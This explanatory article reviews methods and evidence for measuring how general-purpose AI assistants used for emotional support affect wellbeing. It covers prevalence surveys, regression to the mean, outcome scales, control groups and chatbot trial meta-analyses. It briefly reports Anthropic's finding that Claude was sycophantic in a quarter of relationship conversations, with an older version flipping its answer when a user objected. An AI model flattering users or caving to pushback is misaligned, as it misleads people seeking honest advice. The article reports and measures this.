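# Measuring the Wellbeing Effects of General-Purpose AI Assistants Used for Support

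## General assistants as a source of support, and the basics of measuring their effect

General-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are conversational products that companies offer for any task, with no stated medical purpose. People use them to draft letters and fix spreadsheets, and many also talk to them about worries, loneliness and low mood. *Support use* means turning to an assistant for emotional support, personal advice, company or help with coping. It was largely unplanned. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in 2025 that it had not designed Claude for emotional support and connection. Whether support use helps or harms people depends on how it affects their *wellbeing*, meaning how well their lives feel and function. Wellbeing includes mood, satisfaction and relationships, and is broader than the absence of symptoms.

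Companies also sell two more specialised products to people seeking support. A *purpose-built chatbot*, such as Ash, is one that its maker designs and offers to support mental health or wellbeing. A *companion app*, such as Replika, offers a continuing relationship with an artificial character, who may play a friend or romantic partner. One person can use ChatGPT in all these ways in a single evening, and regulators have noticed this overlap. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission began investigating chatbots that act as companions, and the seven companies it ordered to hand over information included OpenAI and Google, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*.

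The distinction still matters because researchers can learn little about general assistants from a good result for a purpose-built chatbot. People who install a purpose-built chatbot have decided to seek help, and they receive roughly the programme its maker planned. A user of a general assistant may ask for a recipe and then start talking about a divorce, and only the user decides how much of the conversation is support.

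### What support use looks like

Most use of general assistants for support is undramatic. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a conversation in which a person asked whether their text messages came across as anxious and clingy. An older version of Claude changed its answer back and forth when the person objected. A newer version replied that the messages themselves were not clingy, but that the person had been describing anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

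Advice seems to be the most common request, even among people who wanted a mental health tool. In *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, 157 respondents named general-purpose AI as a source of mental health support. Of these, 77% used it for advice or problem-solving, 55% to vent or feel heard, and 37% for coping techniques such as reframing a thought. They chose it mainly because it was instantly available (78%) and cheap (74%). Nearly a third called it their main source of support. These people had already sought out a wellbeing chatbot, so they are probably heavier users than most. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* describes a commercial panel of US adults aged 18 to 49. About a third discussed mental health concerns with AI more than once a week, but only 5.5% regularly spent hours doing so. The great majority would still turn first to family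 and friends.

### How common it is

Published estimates of the share of AI users who use AI for mental health support range from 3% to 70%. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, pooled the surveys they could find and estimated about 27%. That average is rough at best, because some surveys reported shares of AI users and others shares of all respondents. The spread is more informative, and most of it comes from differences in how researchers worded the question, whom they surveyed and which denominator they used.

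Two surveys of British teenagers show how much the result depends on the question asked. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers given between February and May 2025 by 24,132 students in England, mostly aged 11 to 18. Only 662 of them (2.7%) had used a general-purpose assistant for mental health support in the past year. *1 in 4 Teens Turning to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (NTD, December 2025) reported a figure of 25% among 13- to 17-year-olds in England and Wales, from a survey by the Youth Endowment Fund.

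Okechukwu and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for at least part of the ninefold gap. Many researchers ask what people use AI for and include mental health among the possible answers. The Oxford team instead asked where students had gone for mental health support, and listed AI platforms alongside options ranging from information websites to specialist services. A student who had asked ChatGPT how to handle a falling-out might well report it in the first kind of survey but not in the second. Age and timing probably contribute too. More than half of the Oxford sample was in the 11-to-14 school stage, and use was rising fast. The same paper cites US surveys of young people in which the share asking chatbots for mental health advice rose from 13.1% in early 2025 to 19.2% that November.

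Adults report more use, but the first figure here excludes people who don't use AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, November 2026) reported that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had sought emotional support, coping advice or similar help from it. Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing on the Israeli science site Hayadan, gives the exact figure as 29.3% of 584 AI users in Israel, rising to 47% among those in severe distress. If six in ten adults in a country used AI, 29.3% of users would be under 18% of adults. That is close to the 16% who had used AI for mental health or emotional wellbeing in an early 2026 survey of 1,343 US adults by KFF, a US health research organisation.

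Some polls also include products other than general-purpose assistants. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* covers all chatbots, and 66% of the users in that poll had turned to general-purpose ones. Other polls may include responses from bots. Bodner and colleagues found that reported use averaged 36% across 14 online polls with no reported identity check and 19% across five that verified identity. They cite research suggesting that bots may produce 30% to 50% of responses to such online surveys. The two sets of polls covered different populations, so bots may not explain the whole difference.

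The companies' own figures look far smaller. In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, 1.9% of conversations concerned relationships, feelings and personal reflection, as The Nightly reported. Anthropic put "affective" conversations with Claude at 2.9% in 2025, a category covering interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic roleplay. Its newest figure, about 6% for March and April 2026, covers a different category, conversations in which people ask what they should do in their personal lives. Careers (26%) and personal finance (11%) make up over a third of those conversations, and relationships only 12%. The definition also excludes people who only want to vent. Because the two Anthropic figures measure different things, the increase from 2.9% to 6% is not evidence that support use doubled.

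OpenAI's newest data are even harder to use for estimating support use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026, sorted into broad topics. OpenAI's data dictionary for the series says that "self-expression" combines relationships and personal reflection with chitchat, games and role play, while self-care advice goes under "practical guidance". Rijo (2026) reported in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that practical guidance was the largest category in the October release, at 28.1% of requests. Some of these requests are for support, but the proportion is unknown. The day of the week also affects such counts. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal conversations rise from about 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when emotional support becomes more common.

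The figures of a third of users and 2% of conversations are consistent. If 100 people each have 50 conversations a month, and 30 of them each have three about something that troubles them, then 30% of users have such conversations, but these make up only 90 of the 5,000 conversations, or 1.8%. For public health, the number of people matters more than the share of conversations, and it is large on any estimate. More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), so even 3% of them would be 30 million.

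### Why getting better afterwards proves little

Asking people how they feel when they start using an assistant for support and again a month later can't show whether it helped, even if everyone answers honestly. People tend to seek support when they feel worst, and bad spells often pass, so some would have felt better without the assistant.

In this hypothetical example, a higher score means more distress. Everyone in a group scores 6 in a good week, 10 in an ordinary week and 14 in a bad one, and each kind of week is equally likely whatever came before. People open the assistant for support only in a bad week, so they all start at 14. Four weeks later, their average without any help is 10, because some are having good weeks, some ordinary and some bad. The table shows what a before-and-after study would find if the assistant had no effect, slightly increased distress or slightly reduced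 it.

| True effect of the assistant | Score at the start | Average four weeks later | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 10 | 4 points |
| Harm: adds 1 point | 14 | 11 | 3 points |
| Benefit: removes 1 point | 14 | 9 | 5 points |

All three rows look like success, so a company with only these scores could not tell which row described its product. In the second row, it would conclude that the product helped users when it had made them worse. Statisticians call the underlying pattern *regression to the mean*, which means that people selected at an extreme moment will, on average, be closer to their usual level at the next measurement.

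Comparing users with non-users produces the opposite error. In the week when users score 14, non-users are having a good or ordinary week and average 8. A survey that week would show users 6 points worse off, and a careless reader would blame the assistant. An assistant with no effect can therefore look harmful in a survey and helpful in a follow-up of the same people.

Real users do differ from non-users in this way. Among the English students, the odds of having used AI for support were 46% higher for each standard deviation (a unit of spread) of depression and anxiety symptoms, and 58% higher for those who often felt lonely, after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. Among 675 US college students, those with severe anxiety or suicidality were about twice as likely as others to use AI for their mental health, according to Mass General Brigham's *Study finds highly distressed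 students use AI for mental health*. A survey in *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* found that US adults who use language models this way also have poorer mental health and quality of life. This problem is called *confounding*, which means that something else, such as a bereavement or a long illness, affects both whether people use the assistant and how they feel later. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

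Help from other sources is also a confounder. Of the 662 students who had used AI for support, 92% had also found support elsewhere, and 46% had used formal services. If such a student feels better by summer, the improvement may be due to a counsellor or a friend, or it may have happened without any help.

Users' own judgments can't establish whether chatbots help, either. In Mental Health UK's poll, two-thirds of chatbot users found them beneficial, and 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential mental health crisis. These answers deserve some weight as reports of experience, but respondents can't know how they would have fared over the same period without the chatbot, and measuring its effect requires that comparison. Anthropic acknowledges the same limitation in its transcripts, which cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead.

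### What a trial adds

A *randomised trial* provides the missing comparison by randomly assigning people to the assistant or to something else. With enough people, the two groups will contain similar numbers who are lonely, recently bereaved or about to recover anyway, and will also be similar in ways that no one thought to measure. Suppose researchers recruit the people in the example during a bad week and give a random half of them the harmful assistant. Both groups improve, one to 11 and the other to 10, so the one-point harm is visible.

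Researchers usually report such a result as an *effect size*, written d or g, which is the difference between two groups' average outcomes divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' scores vary. The standard deviation in the example is about 3.3 points, so a one-point difference is an effect size of about 0.3. Dividing by the standard deviation lets readers compare studies that use different questionnaires.

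*Intention-to-treat* analysis keeps participants in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the tool. If only half of those offered the assistant opened it, and it affected nobody else, the average difference in the example would shrink to half a point, or about 0.15. Dropping the non-users would restore the larger difference but make the comparison unfair, since people who ignore an assistant may differ from those who use it. *Attrition* is the loss of participants who stop using the tool or stop answering the study's questions. The second kind is more serious, because if the people who feel worst stop answering, the average among the rest makes the product look better than it is.

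These measurements inform decisions about how to design the assistant and whether to regulate it. Design choices include when the assistant should disagree with a user and when it should point to other help. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree or flatter, in 25% of conversations about relationships, and used that finding to train a later model whose rate was half its predecessor's. Anthropic measured Claude's replies, so it is still unknown whether users' relationships or moods improved. A trial to inform design choices would compare one version of the assistant with another.

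A regulator has to consider what people would do if the assistant were less available or behaved differently, which varies between users. Of the 662 English students, 52 had used no other support, while nearly half were also in touch with formal services. Restricting the assistant might take away the first group's only support and push some of the second back towards better care, or it might do neither. Whether software legally counts as a medical device depends largely on its *intended use* (in UK and EU law, "intended purpose"), which is the purpose that the law attributes to its maker. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief, argues for regulation partly from the scale of adoption, with national and international figures between 24% and 54%. Figures like these show how many people an effect could reach, but a regulator also needs to know its direction and size,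 and how often an assistant that helps on average seriously harms someone.

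## Choosing what to measure

The choice of outcome can decide whether a trial finds a benefit. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 US college students to Flourish, a purpose-built wellbeing chatbot, or to a waitlist. Over six weeks, students with the app came to report more positive feelings than the waitlist group, and their loneliness fell faster. Depression, anxiety and stress did not differ significantly between the groups, so a trial that measured only these symptoms would have found no significant benefit.

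People who use a general assistant for support are more varied than these students. Some have severe depression and others are having a bad week, so one questionnaire will not suit them all.

### The main scales

The PHQ-9, the most widely used questionnaire for depression, asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of nine symptoms, such as low mood. Each answer is scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). In *The PHQ-9* (2001), Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams compared the scores of 580 patients with interviews by mental health professionals. Of the patients with major depression, 88% scored 10 or more, as did 12% of those without it. Only 7% of the patients had major depression, so most of those who scored this high did not have it, although about a third had a milder depressive disorder. The PHQ-9 measures how severe symptoms are, and a high score is a reason for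 further assessment rather than a diagnosis.

The *GAD-7* works the same way for anxiety, with seven questions about problems such as uncontrollable worry and trouble relaxing. Many researchers use a cut-off of 10, as in *The association between patient engagement and treatment outcome in guided internet-delivered CBT*. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies manual* (2018), which guides public talking-therapy services, uses 8.

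Symptom scales work poorly for people with few symptoms, because their scores have little room to fall. Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022), in *How much change is enough?*, followed 400 UK primary care patients and asked them every two weeks whether they felt better. Among patients with mild problems, only 35% of those who felt better had a PHQ-9 improvement large enough to count, compared with 60% or more of those with worse problems.

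Positive scales avoid some of this difficulty. The *WHO-5*, which WHO (2024) publishes for free, has five statements, including "I have felt calm and relaxed" and "I woke up feeling fresh and rested". None mentions other people, so the WHO-5 covers only part of wellbeing. The *Warwick-Edinburgh scale* has 14 statements and covers more, including feeling useful and feeling close to others.

Loneliness and contact with other people need separate measures because how lonely people feel doesn't always match how much company they have. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of ChatGPT that measured loneliness with an eight-item version of the UCLA scale and used another scale for engagement with family and friends. The trial also measured *emotional dependence*, meaning distress at being separated from the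 chatbot and a feeling of needing it, and *problematic use*, meaning excessive or compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life.

NHS services measure daily functioning with the Work and Social Adjustment Scale, on which patients rate how far a mental health problem interferes with work, home, leisure, social life and family. NHS England tells clinicians to track functioning alongside symptoms because it does not always recover when symptoms do.

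| Scale | Range | Usual cut-off | Smallest change that matters in one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (depression) | 0–27, higher is worse | 10; severity bands start at 5, 10, 15 and 20 | About 2 to 4 points to notice; 6 to exceed measurement error |
| GAD-7 (anxiety) | 0–21, higher is worse | 8 or 10; severity bands start at 5, 10 and 15 | About 2 to 3 points to notice; 4 to exceed measurement error |
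| WHO-5 (wellbeing) | 0–100, higher is better | Below 50 | 10 points |
| Warwick-Edinburgh (wellbeing) | 14–70, higher is better | None built in | About 7 to 9 points to exceed measurement error |
| UCLA, eight items (loneliness) | 1–4, higher is worse | None agreed | None agreed |
| Engagement with family and friends | 0–5, higher is better | Varies by scale | None agreed |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | 1–5, higher is worse | None agreed | None agreed |
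| Problematic use of a chatbot | 1–5, higher is worse | None agreed | None agreed |
| Work and Social Adjustment Scale | 0–40, higher is worse | Not in the NHS table of thresholds | Not in the NHS table of thresholds |

*A New Mental Health Mobile App for Well-Being and Stress Reduction* takes its 10-point WHO-5 threshold from a systematic review of the scale, and other studies use the same figure. But the published score is a total out of 25 multiplied by four, so one person's score can rise by 8 or 12 points and not by 10. In practice, the threshold is 12 points for an individual, though a group's average can still rise by 10.

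Seeking help from people and services has no comparable standard scale, so researchers usually have to count how often participants do it. A trial could ask whether participants had talked to a friend, a doctor or a therapist about a problem, and whether they had put off doing so. Their reasons matter as much as the count, because someone who books a doctor's appointment after using an assistant may have got worse, or the assistant may have persuaded them to get help they had needed for months.

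### When a PHQ-9 score falls from 12 to 9

Suppose a woman scores 12 on the PHQ-9 when she starts using an assistant for support and 9 a month later. By some definitions she has improved. Her score has fallen by 25%, more than the 20% that Kounali and colleagues suggest as a guide for people with moderate symptoms, and is now below the cut-off. The change also meets the definition used in *Effectiveness of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy With Telephone Support*, a trial in patients with chest pain that counted a fall of 3 points or 20% as meaningful.

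*Long-Term Outcomes of a Therapist-Supported, Smartphone-Based Intervention* describes two other definitions, a fall of at least 5 points and a halving of the score to below 10, and she meets neither. Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, pooled two depression trials with 1,122 patients and estimated how far scores must fall before people say they feel better. Someone starting at 12 would have a 50% chance of saying so after a fall of 4 points and a 75% chance after a fall of 6. About a quarter of people starting at 12 would say they felt better even if their score didn't change.

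Her score might also have moved because questionnaires are imprecise. *Minimal detectable change of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9, Patient Health Questionnaire-8* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimated this imprecision from the answers of 42,548 people. The calculation starts with the *standard error of measurement*, which is the standard deviation of scores multiplied by the square root of one minus the scale's reliability. With a standard deviation of about 5.2 and a reliability of 0.84, it is about 2.1 points. A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so the smallest change that can be distinguished from measurement error with 95% confidence is 1.96 × √2 × 2.1, or about 5.8 points. The pooled estimate across 94 studies was 5.7, which supports the 6-point rule the NHS was already using. At 90% confidence the threshold was 4.8, and at 67% it was 2.9.

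The woman's 3-point fall passes only the 67% threshold. Even that threshold may be too low, because Wang and colleagues had too few studies that tested the same people twice, so they estimated reliability from how well the nine answers agreed on one occasion. They also found that the threshold is higher in groups where more people have major depression. She has probably improved a little, but the fall doesn't show that she has recovered from depression, and a before-and-after comparison can't show that the assistant was responsible for the change.

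A 3-point difference between the averages of two randomised groups would mean much more than a 3-point change in one person, because random errors largely cancel out across several hundred people. With a standard deviation of 5.8, as in one of the trials that Bauer-Staeb and colleagues analysed, 3 points is an effect size of about 0.5. But the average can hide people who got worse. If three-quarters of users improved by 6 points and a quarter deteriorated by 6, the average would still fall by 3. Researchers should report how many people in each group improved and deteriorated by at least 6 points, alongside the average.

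### Feeling better now and being better off later

A person can feel relieved and satisfied after a conversation and still end up worse off. For example, a man who dreads telling his partner about a debt might talk to an assistant that helps him find good reasons to wait. He goes to bed calmer and rates the conversation as very helpful, but a month later the debt is larger and his partner has found out. Ratings are especially easy to misread because people may reward warmth or agreement, and experts may prefer a different reply.

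When a patient with post-traumatic stress reports fewer intrusive memories, NHS England advises clinicians to check whether the patient is simply avoiding more reminders. An assistant that made avoidance easier could lower someone's distress for weeks in the same way.

In a large British trial, the effect on wellbeing depended on when it was measured. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with health, work or relationships, and the rest discussed their hobbies. Discussing a problem lowered wellbeing immediately afterwards compared with discussing hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the people given advice said they had followed it, but their wellbeing was no different from that of the hobby group. The trial would have appeared to show harm if it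 had measured wellbeing only right after the conversation, or success if it had measured only whether people followed the advice. It tested a single conversation, so months of support use could have a different effect.

The PHQ-9, GAD-7 and WHO-5 cover the past two weeks, so they can't detect the effect of a conversation that ended ten minutes ago. To measure that, a trial needs a short mood question before and after a sample of conversations. The longer questionnaires belong at the start of the trial and at intervals of two weeks or more after that, as in the Flourish trial, which took measurements at weeks 0, 2, 4 and 6.

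Repeated measurement also limits the bias from attrition. Before NHS services measured patients at every session, many patients had no final score, and these patients tended to have done less well. With a score from every session, NHS England has outcome data for 98.5% of patients who complete a course of treatment.

Researchers should take at least one measurement some weeks after participants stop using the assistant. If participants keep their gains, they may have learned something or changed something in their lives. If they return to their starting point, the assistant may still have been worth having, but as support that helps only while people have access to it. If they fall below their starting point, the period of use may have left them less able to cope. Researchers cannot distinguish these outcomes if the trial ends on the last day of access.

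### When the results disagree

With this many outcomes, some will probably improve while others get worse or stay the same. In the ChatGPT trial, people assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics. Another product could easily reduce loneliness but increase dependence, and its maker would be tempted to publicise the loneliness result.

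Researchers can prevent this by naming one *primary outcome*, and the date they will measure it, before the trial starts. The trial's conclusion then depends on that result, and the other outcomes help to explain it. This also limits false positives. If a trial tests 12 independent outcomes at the usual 5% level and the product affects none of them, there is a 46% chance that at least one will look significant.

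Cachia and colleagues tested about a dozen main outcomes. Six favoured the app, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04, but none would remain significant under the strictest common correction for 12 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.004. Six such results are still more than chance would usually produce, so together they are more convincing than any one alone. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes the results more credible, but two of them work for the app's maker and another holds shares in it. Readers would have more reason to trust a benefit on one outcome that the team had ranked first before seeing the data.

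For a trial among ordinary users of a general assistant, the WHO-5 score at three months is a sensible primary outcome. The questionnaire is short and can detect improvement in people who were never depressed. In a trial that recruits only people with depression, the PHQ-9 would be better. A company testing whether a new model leads more people to get professional help would need to measure help-seeking instead.

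Studies should report harms separately, whatever the primary outcome shows. If loneliness improves by 0.2 standard deviations and dependence worsens by 0.2, an overall score that averages the two will show no effect. The people who became less lonely may also not be the same people who became more dependent. How much dependence is worth accepting for a given reduction in loneliness is a value judgment. Researchers can state beforehand how much harm would make them advise against the product, since that limit is harder to set fairly after seeing the results.

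### The limits of asking people

All the scales in the table rely on self-report. This is unavoidable for loneliness, which is a feeling, but for other outcomes it introduces error that a larger sample will not remove. Participants know whether they received the assistant, and those who expected it to help may answer more positively. Even honest answers can conflict. Bauer-Staeb and colleagues found that in 28% of cases, PHQ-9 changes disagreed with patients' own statements about whether they felt better.

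Answers to the PHQ-9 question about thoughts of death or self-harm need particularly careful interpretation. NHS England calls standardised risk questions very poor predictors when used alone, and notes that four in five people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services were rated "low risk" at their most recent contact. A trial therefore does not show that an assistant is safe just because few participants report such thoughts.

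Contact with other people is easier to check. Participants can keep a short diary or let researchers count their calls and messages. A partner or close friend may also notice withdrawal that the participant doesn't.

Researchers adapted the scales for dependence and problematic use from work on other technologies and on dependence between people, so some questions don't suit general-purpose assistants. A question about distress at losing access makes sense for a game or a romantic partner. But someone who uses ChatGPT for both work and comfort might be distressed to lose it the day before a deadline, and would score as emotionally dependent because of the work. Researchers studying general assistants should ask specifically about support use, and check whether high scorers lose sleep, neglect work or fail when they try to cut down.

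Averages of such scores are also hard to interpret. After a week of use, participants in the ChatGPT trial averaged 1.45 for emotional dependence, where 1 is the lowest possible score. A rise of 0.1 could mean that everyone became slightly more dependent, or that one person in 40 went from the bottom of the scale to the top. Without an agreed cut-off, nobody can say how many people have a problem. There is also no true starting value for people new to chatbots, because they can't be dependent on something they haven't used.

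### Whether reliance is itself a harm

Some researchers and regulators may want to count reliance as a harm even when users feel well, partly because the damage may come later. Fang and colleagues cite research linking emotional dependence on other people to anxiety, depression, substance abuse and violence in relationships. They also cite studies of Replika in which users came to believe that the chatbot had needs they must meet, which sometimes harmed their mental health. If dependence on assistants develops the same way, anyone who waits for wellbeing scores to fall would act too late.

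Reliance also gives a company power over its users. The company can change the assistant's personality, raise the price or withdraw the product, and users who have let friendships lapse will have few other people to turn to. Some people would also consider themselves worse off for losing the ability to make decisions alone, even if it never made them unhappy.

The opposing argument is that people rely on many good things, including friends, therapists and medication, and miss anything that helps them a great deal when it is gone. A scale that counts distress at separation as harm will therefore penalise the most helpful products. Heavy use is an equally poor sign of harm. Fang and colleagues cite research on online games in which deeply involved players fared better than lonely people who played more casually. Loneliness can also cause heavy use, and in that case taking the assistant away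 would not resolve the loneliness.

The case against treating reliance alone as harm is stronger, because a trial can investigate whether reliance is harmful and a definition shouldn't decide that in advance. But the damage may be delayed, which is a good reason to measure dependence in every trial and to follow the people who score highly. Reliance should count as harm when it comes with something that is bad on any view, such as failed attempts to cut down, fewer friends, postponed treatment or worse functioning once access ends. If people who became dependent by the fourth week were no worse off on these measures a year later than similar people who did not, regulators would have much less reason to worry about dependence scores.

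## Choosing a comparison group: lessons from mental health app trials

Even with well-chosen outcomes, a trial's result can depend heavily on what the comparison group gets. Moodivate is an app for depression that prompts people to schedule rewarding activities. *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps* (Bell, Linardon and colleagues, 2026) lists a trial of it in 52 US adults with raised symptoms. The app's effect size was 1.15 compared with a passive control group, which got no alternative from the researchers, but only 0.04 compared with an active control group, which got another activity to take up similar time and attention. In a trial of 42 adults, a similar app, ¡Aptívate!, had effect sizes of 0.36 against a passive control and 0.08 against an active one. Samples this small give only rough estimates, but each trial used the same app in both comparisons.

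An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Four groups start a trial with the same average PHQ-9 score and a standard deviation of 5 points. Six weeks later, every group has improved, but by different amounts.

| How the group spent six weeks | Average fall in PHQ-9 | Chatbot's advantage | Chatbot's effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a chatbot | 3.5 points | – | – |
| On a waitlist for the chatbot | 1 point | 2.5 points | 0.5 |
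| Following their usual habits | 2 points | 1.5 points | 0.3 |
| Writing a journal | 3 points | 0.5 points | 0.1 |

People following their usual habits improve by 2 points because bad spells pass and some people find help. The waitlist group improves by only 1 point because a few of its members put off seeing a doctor while they wait for the chatbot. The journaling group improves by 3 points because journaling gives people a regular time to think about their problems and a reason to hope. The chatbot's maker could truthfully report an effect size of 0.5, even though the chatbot helps only slightly more than journaling.

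### Attention, expectation and waiting

Some of the largest effects reported for chatbots come from waitlist trials. Therabot is a purpose-built generative AI chatbot. Its developers randomly assigned 210 US adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use it for four weeks or join a waitlist. Im and Woo (2025), in *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, put the effect sizes at about 0.85 for depression, 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for eating concerns. They also report that depression fell by 51%, but this is the change within the Therabot group, so it includes any improvement that would have happened on the waitlist.

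Participants given Therabot spent an average of 6.2 hours with it. The waitlist group had no comparable time set aside for their problems, so the trial can't separate the effect of Therabot's therapy techniques from the effect of the time and attention.

The effect of users' expectations is harder to see. In *The digital placebo effect* (2016), Torous and Firth warned that researchers had overlooked the placebo effect while mental health apps multiplied. A *digital placebo effect* is an improvement that comes from using an app and expecting it to help, whatever the app contains. Part of the improvement may be a real lift in mood, and part may only be a change in how people answer the questionnaires.

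Trials with sham apps give some idea of the size of the placebo effect. Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues pooled 30 blinded trials in *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* (2026) and found that PHQ-9 scores in the sham groups improved by 0.44 standard deviations. Their earlier paper, *Magnitude of the Digital Placebo Effect and Its Moderators* (2025), found an improvement of 0.28 in anxiety across 32 trials. Both figures overstate the placebo effect because they are before-and-after changes and include people who would have recovered anyway. Isolating the placebo effect would require another group that gets no app.

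Therabot's advantage over its waitlist is about twice the typical improvement in sham groups, even though the sham figure includes natural recovery and Therabot's does not. Attention and expectation are therefore unlikely to explain all of the advantage. But the comparison is rough, because sham groups varied widely and people with diagnosed disorders may respond more strongly than average.

Being on a waitlist can also distort the result. Researchers often use waitlists because they don't have to build a second product, and because everyone eventually gets the tool, which seems fair and helps recruitment. But someone who expects a free chatbot in six weeks has a reason to put off looking for a counsellor, and may be disappointed at having to wait. If so, the waitlist group may do worse than it would have outside the trial, which would make the chatbot look more helpful than it is. Researchers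 can check whether people put off seeking help by asking both groups what other help they used.

In the Flourish trial, which also used a waitlist, both groups of students could still use their college's existing support services. By week six, the app group's advantage in positive feelings had reached an effect size of 0.33. Part of the app's apparent benefit came from a decline in the waitlist group, whose mindfulness fell while that of students with the app stayed level. The pressures of a college term or being made to wait could explain that fall.

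Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that some of the effects may reflect a general feeling of being supported, or a wish to please the researchers. They point out that 58% of participants mentioned better overall wellbeing when asked only what using the app was like. Those comments suggest students took the app seriously, but they can't replace an active control.

### What 176 app trials found

*Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2024), the largest recent meta-analysis, pooled 176 randomised trials. The average effect size was 0.28 for depression and 0.26 for generalised anxiety, as reported in The Mental Elf's *Apps for depression and anxiety*. With a typical spread of scores, 0.28 is about 1.5 points on the PHQ-9. It also means that about 12 people would have to use an app for one more to benefit than would have in the control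 group.

Those averages combine results from all types of control group. Apps had larger effects against inactive controls than against placebos or usual care, so 0.28 probably overestimates what the apps' content adds. The researchers found this difference when they examined control type alone, and trials with different controls may differ in other ways. The Moodivate and ¡Aptívate! trials are useful because each compared its app with both kinds of control.

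An earlier review of reviews by Goldberg, Lam and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. It combined 14 meta-analyses covering 145 trials and 47,940 participants. Smartphone interventions beat inactive controls by 0.32 to 0.47, but their advantage over other comparison groups was less certain. No result met the reviewers' standard for convincing evidence, which included consistent findings and no sign of publication bias (the tendency for favourable results to be published more often).

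The quality of the trials is another reason for caution. The Mental Elf reports that only 6% of the 176 trials met all five criteria for a low risk of bias, and 39% met just one or two. Linardon, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological quality in randomised clinical trials of mental health apps*, found minimal evidence that quality had improved over the years. Passive controls also remain the norm. Of the 110 studies of self-guided apps that Bell and colleagues collected, 58% used passive controls and 35% used active ones.

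Few trials have compared apps with a treatment known to work. According to Simply Psychology's *Efficacy of Mental Health Smartphone Apps for Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*, the 2024 meta-analysis included only five comparisons with face-to-face treatment and found no significant difference. Five comparisons are too few to show that an app can replace a therapist.

### Two reviews of generative chatbots

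Two meta-analyses published in December 2025 looked at newer chatbots and appear to disagree. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a significant average benefit, while *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) did not.

Zhang and colleagues pooled 14 randomised trials and got an effect size of 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.59. The true average could therefore be anywhere from near zero to about twice the estimate. They report 6,314 participants, but the sample sizes in their table add up to about 2,400, so they probably counted people once for every outcome.

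The trials also have little in common. One gave students 20 minutes with Replika, another used a chatbot to ease anxiety about speaking English, and a third let surgical patients ask ChatGPT about their anaesthetic. Because the trials vary so much, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new setting could lie anywhere between −0.85 and 1.67, a range that includes both serious harm and a very large benefit. Chatbots built mainly for company or emotional support had an effect size of about 0.77, compared with about zero for those built for specific tasks. That is encouraging for support use, but many of the task-based chatbots had purposes such as language teaching, so the difference doesn't show that friendly conversation works better than therapy exercises.

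The type of control made no significant difference in this review, but that doesn't show that attention and expectation are unimportant for generative chatbots. Effects were 0.20 larger against passive controls, and with so few trials the real gap could plausibly be anything from about −0.45 to 0.85. Zhang and colleagues also counted routine care and continued school support as active controls, although neither necessarily takes up as much time and attention as a chatbot does. Of the 14 trials, nine raised some concerns about bias and five had a high risk of it.

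The review's entry rules excluded some of the trials most relevant to general assistants. It left out any trial whose control group also used a chatbot, so it can't show whether one chatbot is better than another. It also left out a single-session trial of Amanda, a relationship chatbot, with 258 participants and a control group that wrote journals. That trial's outcomes included wellbeing and relationship satisfaction, while the review covered only problems such as depression and anxiety. Wellbeing and relationship satisfaction may matter more to someone who asks an assistant how to talk to her sister.

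Du and colleagues pooled 15 studies and separated chatbots based on language models from those that follow written rules. For depression, the language-model chatbots had a larger average effect (0.41 against 0.27), but only the rule-based result was statistically significant. The language-model figure comes from three studies, and its confidence interval runs from −0.73 to 1.55. For anxiety, neither type had a significant effect. The two December reviews are therefore compatible, since both allow for a modest average benefit and neither measures it well.

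Du and colleagues also split the results for rule-based chatbots by control group. For depression, the effect size was 0.29 against a blank control, which was significant, and 0.24 against self-help books, which was not. The two estimates are almost the same, but the comparison with books had too little data, with an interval from −0.98 to 1.45. The difference in significance therefore doesn't show that a chatbot loses its advantage once the other group has something to do.

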